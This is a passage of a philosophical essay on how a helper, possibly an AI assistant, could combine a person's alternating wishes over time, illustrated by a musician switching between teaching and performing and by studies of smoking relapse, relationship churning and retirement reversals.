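# Alternating preferences as a test of rules for combining a person's wishes over time

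## Alternating preferences and the rules for combining them

Alternating preferences are preferences between the same options that reverse and later return at least once. For example, a person leaves a career, misses it, goes back, and leaves again some months later. Others do this with a partner, a city or cigarettes. Philosophers and economists have written a lot about changing wishes, but in their standard examples the person either changes permanently, like the volunteer who adopts a child and comes to put family first, or gives in to a brief temptation and recovers. Repeated reversals pose a different problem, especially for anyone who has to act on the person's behalf.

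Mara, a musician, gives up a settled teaching job to perform. After some months on the road she wants to teach again. She returns to the classroom, but soon wants to go back to performing. Her helper might be a friend with contacts, a paid agent, or an AI assistant authorized to accept and refuse offers for her. At every swing, when one wish gives way to the opposite one, Mara asks the helper to undo the last arrangement. The helper can comply each time, pick one life and hold her to it, or leave her where she is until she settles, which she may never do. A rule of doing what she wants doesn't yet tell the helper which of these to choose, because she wants both lives at different times.

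A phase is a stretch of time in which Mara holds one of the two wishes. A cycle is a full round of phases, ending when she returns to the wish she started with.

### What a rule has to combine

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, explain preferences as comparisons: a person strictly prefers hiking to seeing a film if she wants to hike more than she wants to see the film, and is indifferent if she wants both equally. They treat a preference as a mental state, contrary to the view, long common among economists, that talk of preferences only describes behaviour. The difference matters to a helper because a contract may keep Mara in the classroom for weeks after her preference swings to the stage. On the mental-state view, she already prefers the stage during those weeks, although nothing she does shows it.

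A ranking shows that Mara prefers performing, but not by how much. Bricker (1980) argued in *Prudence* that this is not enough when wishes from different times compete. If only the length of time a person has held a wish counted, how much she cared would make no difference, so strength has to count too. Bricker therefore gave a person a utility function at each moment, which assigns a number to every course her life could take, and he assumed that the functions for different moments share a zero and a unit. He conceded that the resulting precision is "somewhat bogus". The shared scale is still a large assumption, because saying that Mara wanted the stage in March more than she wanted the classroom in June requires a way to measure both wishes in the same units.

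A time-slice is a person as she is during one short period, treated as a unit that has wishes. The length of the period is a matter of choice. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom uses one-minute segments, which he calls point-individuals. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) allows a self to last from one change of preferences to the next, which may be years. A four-month phase contains more than 170,000 of Bostrom's units and exactly one of Pettigrew's, so any rule that counts units must first specify their size. Philosophers also disagree about how the slices of one life bear on each other. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for purposes of rational evaluation, two slices of the same person relate much as slices of two different people do. If so, the wish Mara has in March for the stage puts no more rational pressure on her in June than a colleague's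 wish would.

An aggregation rule turns the wishes a person holds at different times into one instruction. Bricker wanted a similar rule that would merge the rankings of earlier and later selves into a single "timeless" ranking, which might differ from every ranking the person ever had. Pettigrew compares the person to a group whose members pool their preferences by a vote or a weighted average. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he says that the deciding self must give some weight to the future selves who will live with the decision, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices, but that these duties do not fix exact weights. He also allows the deciding self to favour its own values a little. Mara's helper is not one of her selves, so extending that allowance to the helper would need a further argument.

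Wishes also differ in the time they are about. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare called a preference now-for-now if it is about the time at which the person holds it, such as Mara's wish in March to be on stage in March. In March she may also want to be on stage the following December, when by her usual pattern she will want to teach. That is a now-for-then preference. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, shows why the second sort is awkward with an example about a house. Tom is indifferent about selling the house he inherited. His sister once strongly opposed a sale and now mildly favours one. If Tom treats her two wishes "on a par", so that strength alone decides between them, he keeps the house against her present wish. Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that many people would balk at this. But a theory that excludes every wish about another time would also exclude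 deathbed wishes.

Hare's own solution was to require an overriding preference for satisfying, as far as possible, the wishes people hold at each time about that same time. Hajdin (1990) quotes this solution in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory* and remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc.

### Four kinds of rule

A helper could adopt any of these, and each kind has variants:

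- Follow the wish of the moment: at every swing the helper moves Mara to the life she now wants.
- Weigh wishes by length and strength: the helper adds up how long and how strongly Mara wants each life, and arranges the one with the larger total.
- Let the periods of the life vote: each period casts a vote for the life Mara wants during it, and the helper carries out the result.
- Count only wishes whose conditions hold: the helper sets aside any wish that Mara held on a condition which has failed, as when a diner wants dessert later only if she still wants it then, and acts on the rest.

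### Why a single change is easier

When a person changes her mind once, a helper can usually choose between the two wishes using something outside them, often information. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives changing careers as an example of a transformative experience, one that both teaches a person what a life is like and alters her core preferences. Someone who has only taught cannot know what touring will be like for her, so a wish she forms after trying it is arguably better informed. Strohmaier and Messerli note that even once that ignorance is gone, the person must still decide whether to be guided by her current, past or future preferences, or by some aggregate of them.

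Mara reaches this point after her first full cycle. She may learn a little more on each return, and she may forget how dull the hotels were, so information still matters. But it can't be a reason to always favour her latest wish, because then her teaching wish in May would be wiser than her performing wish in April, and her performing wish in August wiser than both. Complete information is also unlikely to bring the phases into agreement. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that what a fully informed person would want still depends on her psychological make-up, and in his cases that make-up is part of what varies.

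Another tie-breaker is how long the new wish will last. Pettigrew describes logging on to social media at one o'clock. Beforehand he wants to spend five minutes there, but once logged on he wants to spend thirty. At 1:31, after logging off, he again thinks five would have been best. Most people side with the earlier wish, and he suggests this may be because the change is brief and reverses itself. They are less ready to do so in the case of adoption, where the new preferences last.

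Mara's wish to perform and her wish to teach are both brief, and each gives way to the other. Because the phases are of similar length, which wish looks like a lapse from her real life depends on where her story starts. If it starts with a performing phase, for example, teaching looks like the lapse. If one wish lasted eleven months and the other a weekend, it would again be plausible to call the shorter one a temptation.

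A rule for combining wishes must also settle whether past wishes count. Bricker imagines a writer whose one passion has been to produce a masterpiece and win posthumous fame. He finishes the manuscript, falls mortally ill, and at the last moment stops caring about fame. If past wishes count, there is a conflict to resolve. If only present and future wishes count, a view Bricker calls future-directed prudence, the writer should clearly leave the manuscript unsent. Bostrom gives a simpler example in which Bob lives for two hours. In the first hour he wants a wall painted blue, and in the second he wants it painted green. The painter comes after his death. If only Bob's latest wish counts, the wall should be green. Bostrom rejects this way of counting, although it does give an answer that doesn't change over time.

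Excluding Mara's past wishes eliminates neither the wish to perform nor the wish to teach, because she has had both before and will have both again. Sorting her wishes by time can only identify the one she has now, and in a few months she will have the other.

A helper might prefer to act first and ask afterwards. Pettigrew discusses such a test from Thaler and Sunstein, which permits steering a person's choice if, once she knows how it was done, she is happy with both the steering and the result. He doubts the test even when preferences change only once, since a government that manipulated someone into adopting a child could count on the parent's later gratitude. The test has a simpler problem in Mara's case, where the same arrangement passes if the helper asks in one phase and fails if the helper asks in the next.

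Bykvist's own proposal runs into the same difficulty. He considers a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or play folk fiddle in Sweden and who will come to prefer whichever life she takes up, and an unmarried person who will prefer the opposite of whatever he chooses. He concludes that only a person's attitude to a life while leading it affects how good that life is for her. But he assumes that this attitude keeps the same strength throughout the life, which sets aside conflicts over time. This assumption excludes Mara's case, because her attitude to teaching reverses while she is teaching.

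### Mara's months in numbers

We can compare the rules using an example with invented numbers. For 4 months Mara wants to perform, with strength 3, and for the next 3 months she wants a settled teaching job, with strength 2. This 7-month cycle then repeats.

Each month adds the current strength to her total if she leads the life she then wants, and subtracts it if she does not. Each switch from one life to the other costs c, in the same units. Over any period,

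total = (sum over the months of s × x) − c × n,

where s is the strength of that month's wish, x is +1 if her life matches the wish and −1 if it does not, and n is the number of switches. A month on stage during a performing phase adds 3, and a month in the classroom during the same phase subtracts 3, so getting one such month wrong costs her 6. In a teaching phase the difference is 4. The switching cost c stands for lost seniority, a forfeited deposit on a flat, the patience of a head teacher. It is the same in both directions and never grows, which is generous, since a fifth resignation probably costs more than the first.

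In the even case, each phase lasts 3 months and both wishes have strength 1. Neither length nor strength favours either life, so a rule that relies on them cannot choose between the two.

A low total is evidence against a rule only for someone who accepts the way of scoring, which is not neutral. The score counts only now-for-now preferences, so if Mara wants in March to be performing in December, that wish adds nothing. It adds strengths across phases, which someone who doubts Bricker's shared scale will reject, and it is closer to weighing by length and strength than to the other kinds of rule. It also treats a month in the less wanted life as a loss. Bykvist separates preferring one thing to another from favouring it, so a person can favour two lives and favour one of them more. If Mara likes teaching well enough even while she would rather be on stage, those months should add a little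 instead of subtracting 3, and each mistake by the helper would lower the total by less.

### Four outcomes to watch for

A helper flip-flops when they repeatedly reverse course because the rule's verdict keeps reversing. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, opens with a small example: you pay a nickel to trade your banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back, and you end with the same banana and ten cents less. Doody holds that ending up worse off by your own lights over a series of choices is "not necessarily irrational", and that it looks foolish because we want to tell flattering stories about ourselves in which our tastes are steady. If Doody is right, an untidy CV is a poor reason for refusing Mara. Unlike the fruit trader, she also gains something by switching, namely months in a life she wants. Anyone who criticizes the helper for flip-flopping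 has to show that the switches do more harm than those months are worth, or that the harm falls on other people, such as a class that loses its teacher in mid-term.

Some reversals do seem bad on any view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells John Broome's version of Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice his son and turns back at the foot of the mountain. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they leave him worse off than if he had never set out, because his son no longer trusts him. Mara would do something equivalent if she resigned and then asked for her job back before her first concert, since she would incur c twice without getting a month on stage.

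Paralysis means that the rule gives no instruction, or only the instruction to leave things as they are. It can result from an exact tie or from incommensurability, where neither option is better but the two are not equally good. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes these with an example in which Kay cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. If the two were equally good, adding a seventh day at the beach would settle the matter, but it does not. The even case is a tie by construction, so a slight rise in either strength would break it. If nobody can compare Mara's strengths across phases, a slight rise will not help. Leaving her alone may be sensible when c is high. The objection is that she then stays in whichever life she happened to be leading when the helper took over, even though nobody chose that life for a reason.

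Lock-in occurs when the rule settles on one phase's wish and overrides the other phase for good. Pettigrew raises this worry about resolute choice, the policy of adopting the plan you now like best and keeping to it whatever you later want. He says it gives the "dead hand of the past" too tight a grip. If the rule locked Mara into performing, she would spend three months in every seven in a life she wants to leave. But a person may want one of her phases overruled. Bricker thinks that his writer, if asked in youth whether to let his altered later self decide about the manuscript, would have said "definitely not!" The objection to lock-in is strongest when the overruled phase never agreed to be overruled, and weaker when Mara, in both phases, would rather have one life than keep paying for moves.

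The last outcome is help that arrives in the wrong phase. In one of Doody's cases, a game-show contestant attaches a $50 voucher to a beach holiday, then comes to prefer skiing and forgoes the money. Doody calculates that attaching it to the beach was reasonable as long as a change of heart was no more likely than not. Mara's helper takes the same risk whenever an arrangement takes time. If a teaching post takes three months to find and Mara asks for one at the start of a teaching phase, it begins on the day she wants the stage again. In the even case, a constant three-month delay puts her in the wrong life every month, and she also loses c with each move. Because her preferences change regularly, though, the helper could start looking before she asks. A post that arrives too late for one teaching phase could also be used in the next, if the school will hold it.

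## Why people go back and forth, and how often

A helper needs to know why Mara's wishes reverse, but can't tell from her record of resignations and returns, because at least five causes can produce the same record. The causes differ in what triggers the next reversal and in what would happen if the helper stopped complying and left her on stage.

| Cause | What brings on the next swing | If the helper leaves Mara on stage |
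|---|---|---|
| Mood or season (time-driven reversal) | The passing of time | She wants to teach for some months, then wants the stage again |
| Getting what she wanted (choice-driven reversal) | Months spent touring | She wants to teach, and goes on wanting it until she gets it |
| Temptation | A reward close at hand | She wants a teaching post whenever one is about to start, and is glad of the stage once the chance has gone |
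| New information | A fact she did not know before | She wants to teach until she learns something that favours the stage |
| Satiation | Having had enough for now | She wants a spell in the classroom, as she always said she would |

The numerical case assumes that Mara's wishes reverse on a fixed schedule, whatever the helper does. Moods can alternate this way, as in bipolar disorder. Suppose instead that touring wears her out after 4 months and the classroom after 3. As long as the helper grants every request at once, her wishes change at the same times as before, so nobody could tell the two causes apart.

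A helper who always complies can't tell whether Mara's reversals are time-driven or whether complying keeps the cycle going, but a refusal would show which. Suppose the helper keeps her on stage after month 4, when she wants to teach. If her reversals are time-driven, she will want the stage again from month 8. If they are choice-driven, she will still want to teach in month 8 and in month 20, because only months in a classroom would change her mind. The preferences of Bykvist's unmarried man are also choice-driven, since he will prefer the opposite of whatever he chooses.

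New information explains single reversals better than repeated ones. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish a fundamental change in what a person wants from a change that comes from learning something about the world, and they mention the possibility that only the second kind ever happens. For that to explain Mara's reversals, she would have to keep learning things that favor opposite choices, or the facts themselves would have to alternate, as when a school can afford a music teacher only in some terms. If the facts alternate, her underlying preference is stable, and the helper can follow her latest wish because it takes account of the latest facts.

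### Why satiation is not a change of mind

A person can ask for different things at different hours without changing her preferences. Suppose she always prefers to work when rested and to rest when tired. In the morning she already agrees that she should be in bed at midnight, and at midnight she still agrees that she was right to work in the morning. Her time-slices have the same preferences about any given hour, so an aggregation rule has no conflicting preferences to combine, and the helper only has to find out how tired she is.

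*Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a short online essay, has similar examples about fruit. Someone might like apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, or want oranges only after a week of eating apples. The essay also considers a person who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but who may wrongly predict that she will want apples again. If she does, a helper who asks her only today will buy the wrong fruit. She has one ranking and has mispredicted her circumstances, so her mistake is a good reason to ask her more than once but doesn't show that her wishes conflict.

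One could try to redescribe every alternation in this way, so that Mara has a single stable preference for performing when she feels like performing and teaching when she feels like teaching. This description fits only if she accepts it in both phases, and her now-for-then preferences show whether she does. If in March she wants to be teaching in December, provided that she wants to teach by then, her preferences in the two phases agree, and the helper only has to judge whether each move is worth its switching cost. If in March she wants to be on stage in December even though she knows she will then want to teach, her preferences in the two phases conflict over the same month, and an aggregation rule has to settle the conflict.

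So the cause of a swing does not by itself decide whether there is a problem. Someone who skis in winter and swims in summer switches with the calendar, but their view of what to do in each season stays the same. Satiation and choice-driven reversal both come from getting what one wanted, but the satiated person endorsed the switch in advance. The fruit essay suggests that people may have a general wish to follow their different tastes at different times, which would make many apparent conflicts cases of satiation. In a comment on the essay, a reader suspects that much of the real inconsistency is in these general wishes. Mara, for example, might want freedom to change her mind when she is on tour and a settled life when she is teaching, so her general wish would alternate too.

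### How temptation makes a reversal recur

Hyperbolic discounting is a standard model of temptation. In this model a reward loses value steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that:

V = A/(1 + hD),

where V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is its size when it arrives, D is the delay, and h measures how steeply she discounts.

Let h be 1 per day, and let a person choose between 5 units on day 10 and 10 units on day 15. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and the larger one 10/16, or 0.63, so she plans to wait for the larger. On day 10 the smaller reward is available immediately and worth 5, while the larger is still five days away and worth 10/6, or 1.67. She now prefers the smaller one, although neither reward has changed and she has learned nothing. The values cross on day 6, when each is worth 1.

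The crossing point is day 5 + 1/h, so a person who discounts more steeply switches to the smaller reward earlier. A person whose h is 0.2 or lower never strictly prefers the smaller reward. Discounting alone is not enough to cause a reversal. If each day of delay took 10% off a reward's value, the larger reward would be worth 1.18 times the smaller on days 0, 6 and 10, and her preference would not change.

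A single offer produces a single lapse, but she will reverse repeatedly if the same choice recurs every 20 days, with the smaller reward on days 10, 30, 50 and so on, and the larger one five days after each. On day 11 the next small reward is 19 days away and worth 0.25, while the large one that follows it is worth 0.40. She again intends to hold out for the larger reward, until the values cross on day 26. From then until day 30 she wants the smaller one. After that the next pair is far off, so she wants to hold out again. In every 20 days, she prefers the larger reward for 16 days and the smaller for 4. This alternation has no natural end, because h stays the same and the offers keep coming. For a smoker, whose next cigarette is never far away, a full cycle may take an hour.

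The swing follows the distance to the reward, so a helper can recognize temptation by postponing the reward, which should move the swing with it. Many people would then side with the longer-range wish. But to a helper who measured strength by V, the wish for the smaller reward would seem stronger, because the smaller reward leads by 3.33 on day 10, while the larger one leads by only 0.17 on day 0. The result of any rule that counts strength therefore depends on the day someone measures it.

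### How often people quit and resume

Researchers have followed smokers more closely than most other people who go back and forth. In *Natural history of attempts to stop smoking*, Hughes, Solomon and colleagues (2014) had 152 smokers who planned to quit within three months phone an automated line every night for 12 weeks. The smokers received no treatment from the researchers. They reported how many cigarettes they had smoked, any attempts to quit, and whether they intended to smoke the next day. Sixty per cent switched more than once among smoking, cutting down and abstaining. Most attempts to quit (79%) lasted less than a day, and 18% of the participants were abstinent at 12 weeks. Those who tried early and failed were more likely to try later (86%) than those who made no early attempt (67%).

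Everyone in the sample already had a plan to quit, so the 60% figure is not an estimate for all smokers. The figure also includes people who only cut down and then resumed.

Further attempts usually fail as well. In *If at first you don't succeed, when should you try again?*, Jackson, West and Brown (2020) analysed 823 smokers who had failed once and tried again. The second attempt succeeded for 13.8% of those who waited less than three months, 17.5% of those who waited three to six months, and 19.0% of those who waited six to twelve months. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study does not establish whether waiting helps.

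If every later attempt had a 17% chance of success, a smoker would need about six more attempts on average. The true number is probably higher, because people who find quitting easy succeed early, and those who remain have worse odds. Surveys that rely on memory also miss attempts. In the nightly-call study, 17% of smokers left brief attempts out of the survey at the end, only weeks after making them.

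Couples also separate and reunite often. *Relationship Churning in Emerging Adulthood* (Halpern-Meekin, Manning and colleagues, 2012) reports on 792 young people who were dating or living with a partner, or had recently done so. According to Bowling Green State University's *Young adulthood marked by relationship ‘churning’* (2013), they were 17 to 24 years old, and the researchers drew them at random from the enrolment records of 62 schools in one Ohio county. About 44% had broken up with their current or latest partner and got back together. A summary by the Guttmacher Institute gives an average of 2.4 reconciliations among those who had broken up at least once, so many of these couples had reunited more than once. Reconciliation was more common where partners reported more conflict, and less common where they reported more commitment.

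The proportion is higher when researchers count every relationship a person has had. Dailey (2019), in *Description and Prevalence of On-Again/Off-Again Relationships*, puts it at about two-thirds across student, community and online samples, with an average of two to three renewals. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Relationship Instability*, a thesis, cites figures of roughly 37% for cohabiting couples and 23% for married ones, so the pattern extends beyond the young and unmarried.

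These reversals may do more harm as they accumulate. Dolan (2026), in *New research links on-again, off-again relationships to increased psychological and physical symptoms*, reports on a study in which breaking up and reuniting was linked to more symptoms through stress that built up over time. Mara's constant c does not account for this build-up.

Many people reverse their retirement. *Back to Work* (Maestas 2010) used data from the US Health and Retirement Study, which interviewed people born between 1931 and 1941, and their spouses, every two years from 1992 to 2002. Among 1,092 retirees whom the survey followed for at least six years, 26.4% later took a job or went from part-time back to full-time work. The figure rises to 39.7% under a definition based on working hours alone, partly because that definition counts unemployed people as retired. These figures count each person once, however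 many times they returned to work, so they don't measure how many people kept alternating.

Maestas also knew what these people had wanted beforehand, because interviewers in 1992 had asked working respondents whether they wanted to stop paid work entirely when they retired or keep doing some. Of those who worked after retiring, 82% had expected to, and Maestas concludes that most returns were planned. Someone who carries out a plan to stop and start again has not changed her mind. Maestas suggests that burnout may push people into retirement and that recovery may then make work attractive again. A worker who foresees this is a clear case of satiation.

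The 82% is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because 62% of those who did no work after retiring had given the same answer. It is more informative that 52% of the people who had expected to work went on to do so, compared with 29% of those who had not expected to. Stated plans predicted later work to some extent, but many people did not do what they had expected.

A minority returned to work without having planned to. Before retiring, 21% of this group worried about not being productive, and afterwards 34% were bothered by it, while the share troubled about income stayed at 38%. Among people who had expected to stop working and did, the share troubled about productivity stayed at 22%. Those who returned unexpectedly had apparently liked retirement less than they thought they would, so new information is the most likely cause of their reversal.

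### What would show that a preference reversed

All of these figures count what people did, which can differ from what they wanted. In the nightly-call study, 72% of attempts to quit came without a prior intention to quit, and many intentions led to no attempt. Some of the unplanned attempts may have followed a wish that arose the same morning, after the previous night's call. But a smoker who lights a cigarette ten hours into an attempt may still want to stop and be unable to, in which case only her behaviour alternates.

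Two studies that asked smokers about their wishes several times a day found that those wishes changed less than the record of quitting and relapsing might suggest. In *Stable and momentary psychosocial correlates of everyday smoking*, only 25% of participants reported at every prompt that they had no intention to quit, and the researchers describe considerable variation among most of the others. However, the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.84. The remaining 16% reflects variation in each person's answers, including careless ones. Neither a smoker's average intention to quit nor changes in that intention significantly predicted whether she was smoking at a given moment.

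A newer study, *Within-Day Dynamics of Self-Efficacy and Smoking Attitudes*, asked people to rate their motivation to quit from 1 to 7. Answers from the same day had a correlation of 0.80, so the researchers kept only each day's last answer. They recorded separately whether smoking felt good or bad at that moment and whether the person had skipped any cigarettes that day. Recording these separately is useful because the feeling can change several times while the wish to quit stays the same.

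Prices and rules can also make people's behaviour alternate while their preferences stay the same. Maestas points out that until 2006 US law generally prevented people below their pension plan's normal retirement age from drawing the pension while remaining regular employees of the same firm. A worker who steadily wanted both a pension and some paid work had to leave one job and find another, so she appeared to retire and come back. One partner can end a relationship alone, but both have to agree to resume it. The Ohio researchers interviewed only one partner, so some respondents may have wanted to stay together throughout. Someone may also return to a former partner because she can't afford the rent alone.

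Records of behaviour can miss reversals too. Among Maestas's retirees, 34% had expected to work and did not. Of these, 27% had a decline in health, compared with 18% of those who had expected to work and did. Some may have wanted to return to work but been unable to.

To establish that a preference reversed and came back, a study would have to do several things that none of these studies does together.

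- It would ask the same person to rank the same two options at least three times, since a third answer is needed to show that the original wish has returned. A fall in motivation from 6 to 3 may leave her still wanting to quit. Two different answers may also be mere noise, a difficulty that recurs in the ratings people give to train AI systems.
- It would keep the terms of the choice fixed. Asking Mara whether she would rather teach or perform if both posts were open, at the same pay and with no notice to work out, removes most of the effects of price and lack of alternatives.
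- It would leave gaps between questions shorter than the phases. Interviews every two years, as in the retirement survey, would find Mara wanting the stage at the start and after two years, the classroom after four, the stage after six, the classroom after eight and the stage after ten. The record would show 4 reversals in ten years, when she had in fact had 34.
- It would ask what she wants for later as well as for now, in order to separate disagreement between phases from satiation.
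- It would include people who did not get what they asked for. Without them, time-driven and choice-driven reversals look the same.

A helper who asks Mara every week which life she wants may change her answer by asking. Hughes, Keely and colleagues (2005), in *Intentions to quit smoking change over short periods of time*, randomly assigned 115 American and Swedish smokers to report their intentions either four times in 30 days or only at the beginning and end. Nobody received treatment, but the smokers who answered four times moved further towards quitting.

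## Following the wish of the moment

A helper who follows the wish of the moment puts Mara on stage while she wants the stage and in the classroom while she wants the classroom. The obvious argument for this is that Mara in June has to do the teaching, and in June she wants to teach, whatever she wanted in April. But people who recommend following the wish of the moment may mean either of two rules, which give different results as soon as moving between the stage and the classroom has any downside.

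### Wishes about now and wishes about later

Besides now-for-now and now-for-then preferences, Hare distinguishes then-for-then preferences, which a person will have at a later time about that time. In March, Mara wants to be on stage in December, but she can see that by then she will want to teach. The first wish is a now-for-then preference and the second is a then-for-then preference, so in March there are two wishes about December to consider.

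Hare chose between them in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Under the requirement that Hajdin said could look ad hoc, only now-for-now and then-for-then wishes count, so Mara's December wish matters and her March wish about December does not. The aim is to satisfy such wishes as much as possible over her whole life. A helper who applied the requirement in March would therefore already take December into account, and might refuse a request that would do some good in March but more harm later.

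Hare did not think he had settled the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes his belief that a full account "would assign weight to all preferences", which would bring the March wish back in. The entry explains why leaving that wish out fits poorly with his theory. Hare held that to ask what ought to be done is to imagine being each person affected, and to give that person's preferences weight as if they were one's own. Someone who takes on Mara's preferences in March also takes on her wish about December, and the meaning of "I" or "ought" gives no reason to drop it.

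Now-for-now preferences also don't have to be about feelings. Hare considered it an advantage of his theory that it could accommodate a preference for an ordinary life over a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. So even a helper who counts only now-for-now wishes has to find out what Mara wants, not just make each month enjoyable.

### Diagonalism

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, arrives at a similar restriction by asking how well a person fares at a given time. He puts her attitudes in a matrix, with a row for each time at which she has an attitude and a column for each time it is about. A positive number means that she favours her life at that time, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. His opening case, from Thomas Nagel, is a person who prefers her adventurous youth while she is young and her quiet old age once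 she is old:

| | Towards youth | Towards old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Attitude in old age | 1 | 2 |

Bykvist's view, which he calls diagonalism, is that a time is good for you to the degree that you favour it at that time. Only the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right matter, and here they contain 4 and 2. On this view, both periods are good for her, and her youth is better.

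Mara's matrix can use one month from each phase, April and June, because Bykvist assumes periods of equal length. Suppose she dislikes the other life just as much in advance and in retrospect as she would while leading it. If the helper complies with her wishes, so that she tours in April and teaches in June, the matrix is:

| | Towards April, on tour | Towards June, in the classroom |
|---|---|---|
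| Attitude in April | 3 | −3 |
| Attitude in June | −2 | 2 |

The diagonal entries are 3 for April and 2 for June, the same amounts these months add to her total in the numerical case. If the helper keeps her on stage in June, the June entry becomes −2.

Bykvist's first reason for diagonalism is that it provides a stable standard. If the value of a period depended on when someone asked about it, nobody could say whether a life was getting better or worse. Stability matters more for a person whose preferences alternate than for one whose preferences change once, since under a shifting standard the helper would have to reassess all of Mara's past months each time her preferences switched. Under diagonalism, April stays slightly better than June whenever she looks back.

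Bykvist also appeals to the resonance constraint, the idea that nothing can be good for a person if she is alienated from it. He finds it odd to claim that a time resonates with you if it will "leave you completely cold when you lead it". An April wish for June can't make June resonate with you, because you have the wish in April, not in June. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, gives an example that supports the same view. Gary, aged 21, longs to live in Japan and joins a Japanese company in the hope of being posted there. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, and when he is 30 the company sends him there for two years. Choo thinks that living in Japan does not in itself benefit Gary at either age.

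Ranking times by the diagonal can go against a unanimous preference. In one of Bykvist's matrices, a person at the earlier time rates that time −2 and the later one −4, and at the later time she rates them 4 and 2. She prefers the earlier time on both occasions. But she disliked living through the earlier time and likes living through the later one, so Bykvist ranks the later one higher. He adds that ranking times by unanimous preference can produce a cycle. With three times, a person can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, and hold each preference at both of the times compared. On the diagonal of his matrix for this case, the three times are equally good.

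This concerns how well Mara fares in a given month. (*Prudence for Changing Selves* takes a parallel approach to possible lives, counting only how a person feels about a life while leading it.) For a life as a whole, Bykvist thinks it would be a mistake to count only the diagonal, because people want things to happen in a certain order. They want to work hard before anyone thanks them, and they prefer a relationship that starts badly and ends well to the reverse. A child who grows up in adversity, longs for a fulfilling life and eventually gets one has gained something. Bykvist locates this gain in the shape of the life, and it does not make the childhood any less bad. He leaves open how much such wishes weigh against wishes about the present, and suggests that it may depend on how long the person held them and how they arose.

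The missing weight matters because a helper arranges Mara's years. Let each off-diagonal entry, which records a wish in one month about the other, count for a fraction w of a diagonal one. Complying with her wish in each month gives a total of 5 − 5w. Keeping her on stage for both gives 1 + w, since in April she favours both months at 3 and in June she disfavours both at 2. The totals are equal when w is two-thirds, and complying does better when w is lower, before subtracting any loss from switching.

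### Moreno's objection

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that the diagonal answers neither of the two questions people ask about a time in someone's life. In her example, a person owns a watch and a ring all her life. When young she values the watch at 10 and the ring at −5, and when old she values them at −3 and 7. One question is how well off she is when young, given how she then feels about both objects. The answer is the sum of the row for her youth, 5. The other question is how good the watch is for her over her life, and the answer is the sum of the watch's column, 7. Nobody confuses these questions when they are about objects, but they are easier to confuse when they are about periods of life, because April is both a time when Mara has attitudes and a thing she has attitudes about.

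Moreno then tries to explain why diagonalism still seems right. A young person who loves grapes may say that having grapes is good, while knowing that she will dislike them when she is old. Usually she means only that she would enjoy some now, and doesn't care whether her older self has any. Moreno calls such an attitude counterfactual. If all of a person's attitudes to other times are like this, her selves do not disagree, and only the attitudes on the diagonal count. But if the young self does care what the old self has, Moreno sees no good reason to ignore that when judging how well off the young self is.

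The same distinction separated satiation from a real conflict between phases. A helper can use the diagonal in a case of satiation without ignoring anything Mara cares about, but if her phases conflict over the same month, the diagonal leaves out a wish she has. The objection therefore applies exactly when a helper needs an aggregation rule. Moreno counts a life's wellbeing as the sum of all the cells. In Mara's two months, complying scores 0 and keeping her on stage scores 2, even if moving is free.

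Moreno's reply to one of Bykvist's examples is less convincing. In the example, a person disfavours her present and favours her future equally strongly, and later favours her present and disfavours her past equally strongly. Each row sums to zero, so by the row count she is no better off later, even though she has gone from disliking her life to liking it. Moreno accepts this result, and imagines the young self saying that the hope of a better time made life worth living. But that hope would have comforted her just as much if the better time had never come, and the row counts the arrival of that time, not her expectation of it.

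Perhaps only wishes about the future should drop out. Choo defends this asymmetry with the case of Helen, who sings karaoke as a student without caring how well, loses interest for decades, and takes up singing seriously at 50. She now wants to have sung well as a student, and Choo thinks she benefits at 50 if she did. For a person who changes her mind once, dropping wishes about the future removes half of the disagreement between her selves. For Mara it removes less, because her next performing phase begins in August, and she can then wish she had spent June on tour. If a thwarted wish about the past harms her, just as a satisfied one benefits her, spending June in the classroom still counts against complying.

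Moreno concedes that people seldom regret a hard past as strongly as they hated living through it. If that holds for Mara, her off-diagonal attitudes are weaker than the −3 and −2 assumed above, and w must be higher for them to outweigh the diagonal. The case for following her wishes then depends on how much she minds her teaching months when she is on tour, which a helper can ask her about.

### The present phase or the whole life

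Suppose the helper does count only now-for-now wishes. There are still two ways to serve them.

Under the present-phase rule, the helper serves Mara's current wish for as long as the phase lasts and ignores what comes afterwards. An AI assistant rewarded in real time for her approval could end up with a similarly short horizon. Under the sum rule, the helper picks the arrangement with the largest total of now-for-now satisfaction over her whole life, after subtracting the burden of the moves. Hare's requirement is a version of the sum rule. When moving is no burden, both rules have the helper follow every change in her wishes, which is probably why people confuse them.

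In the numerical case, Mara wants to perform for 4 months with strength 3 and to teach for 3 months with strength 2. Over one cycle the possible totals are:

- following every swing: (4 × 3) + (3 × 2) − 2c = 18 − 2c
- performing throughout: (4 × 3) − (3 × 2) = 6
- teaching throughout: −(4 × 3) + (3 × 2) = −6

Under the sum rule, following her wish of the moment is better than performing throughout only if 18 − 2c is more than 6, that is, if c is under 6. If c is higher, the rule favors performing permanently, which is lock-in.

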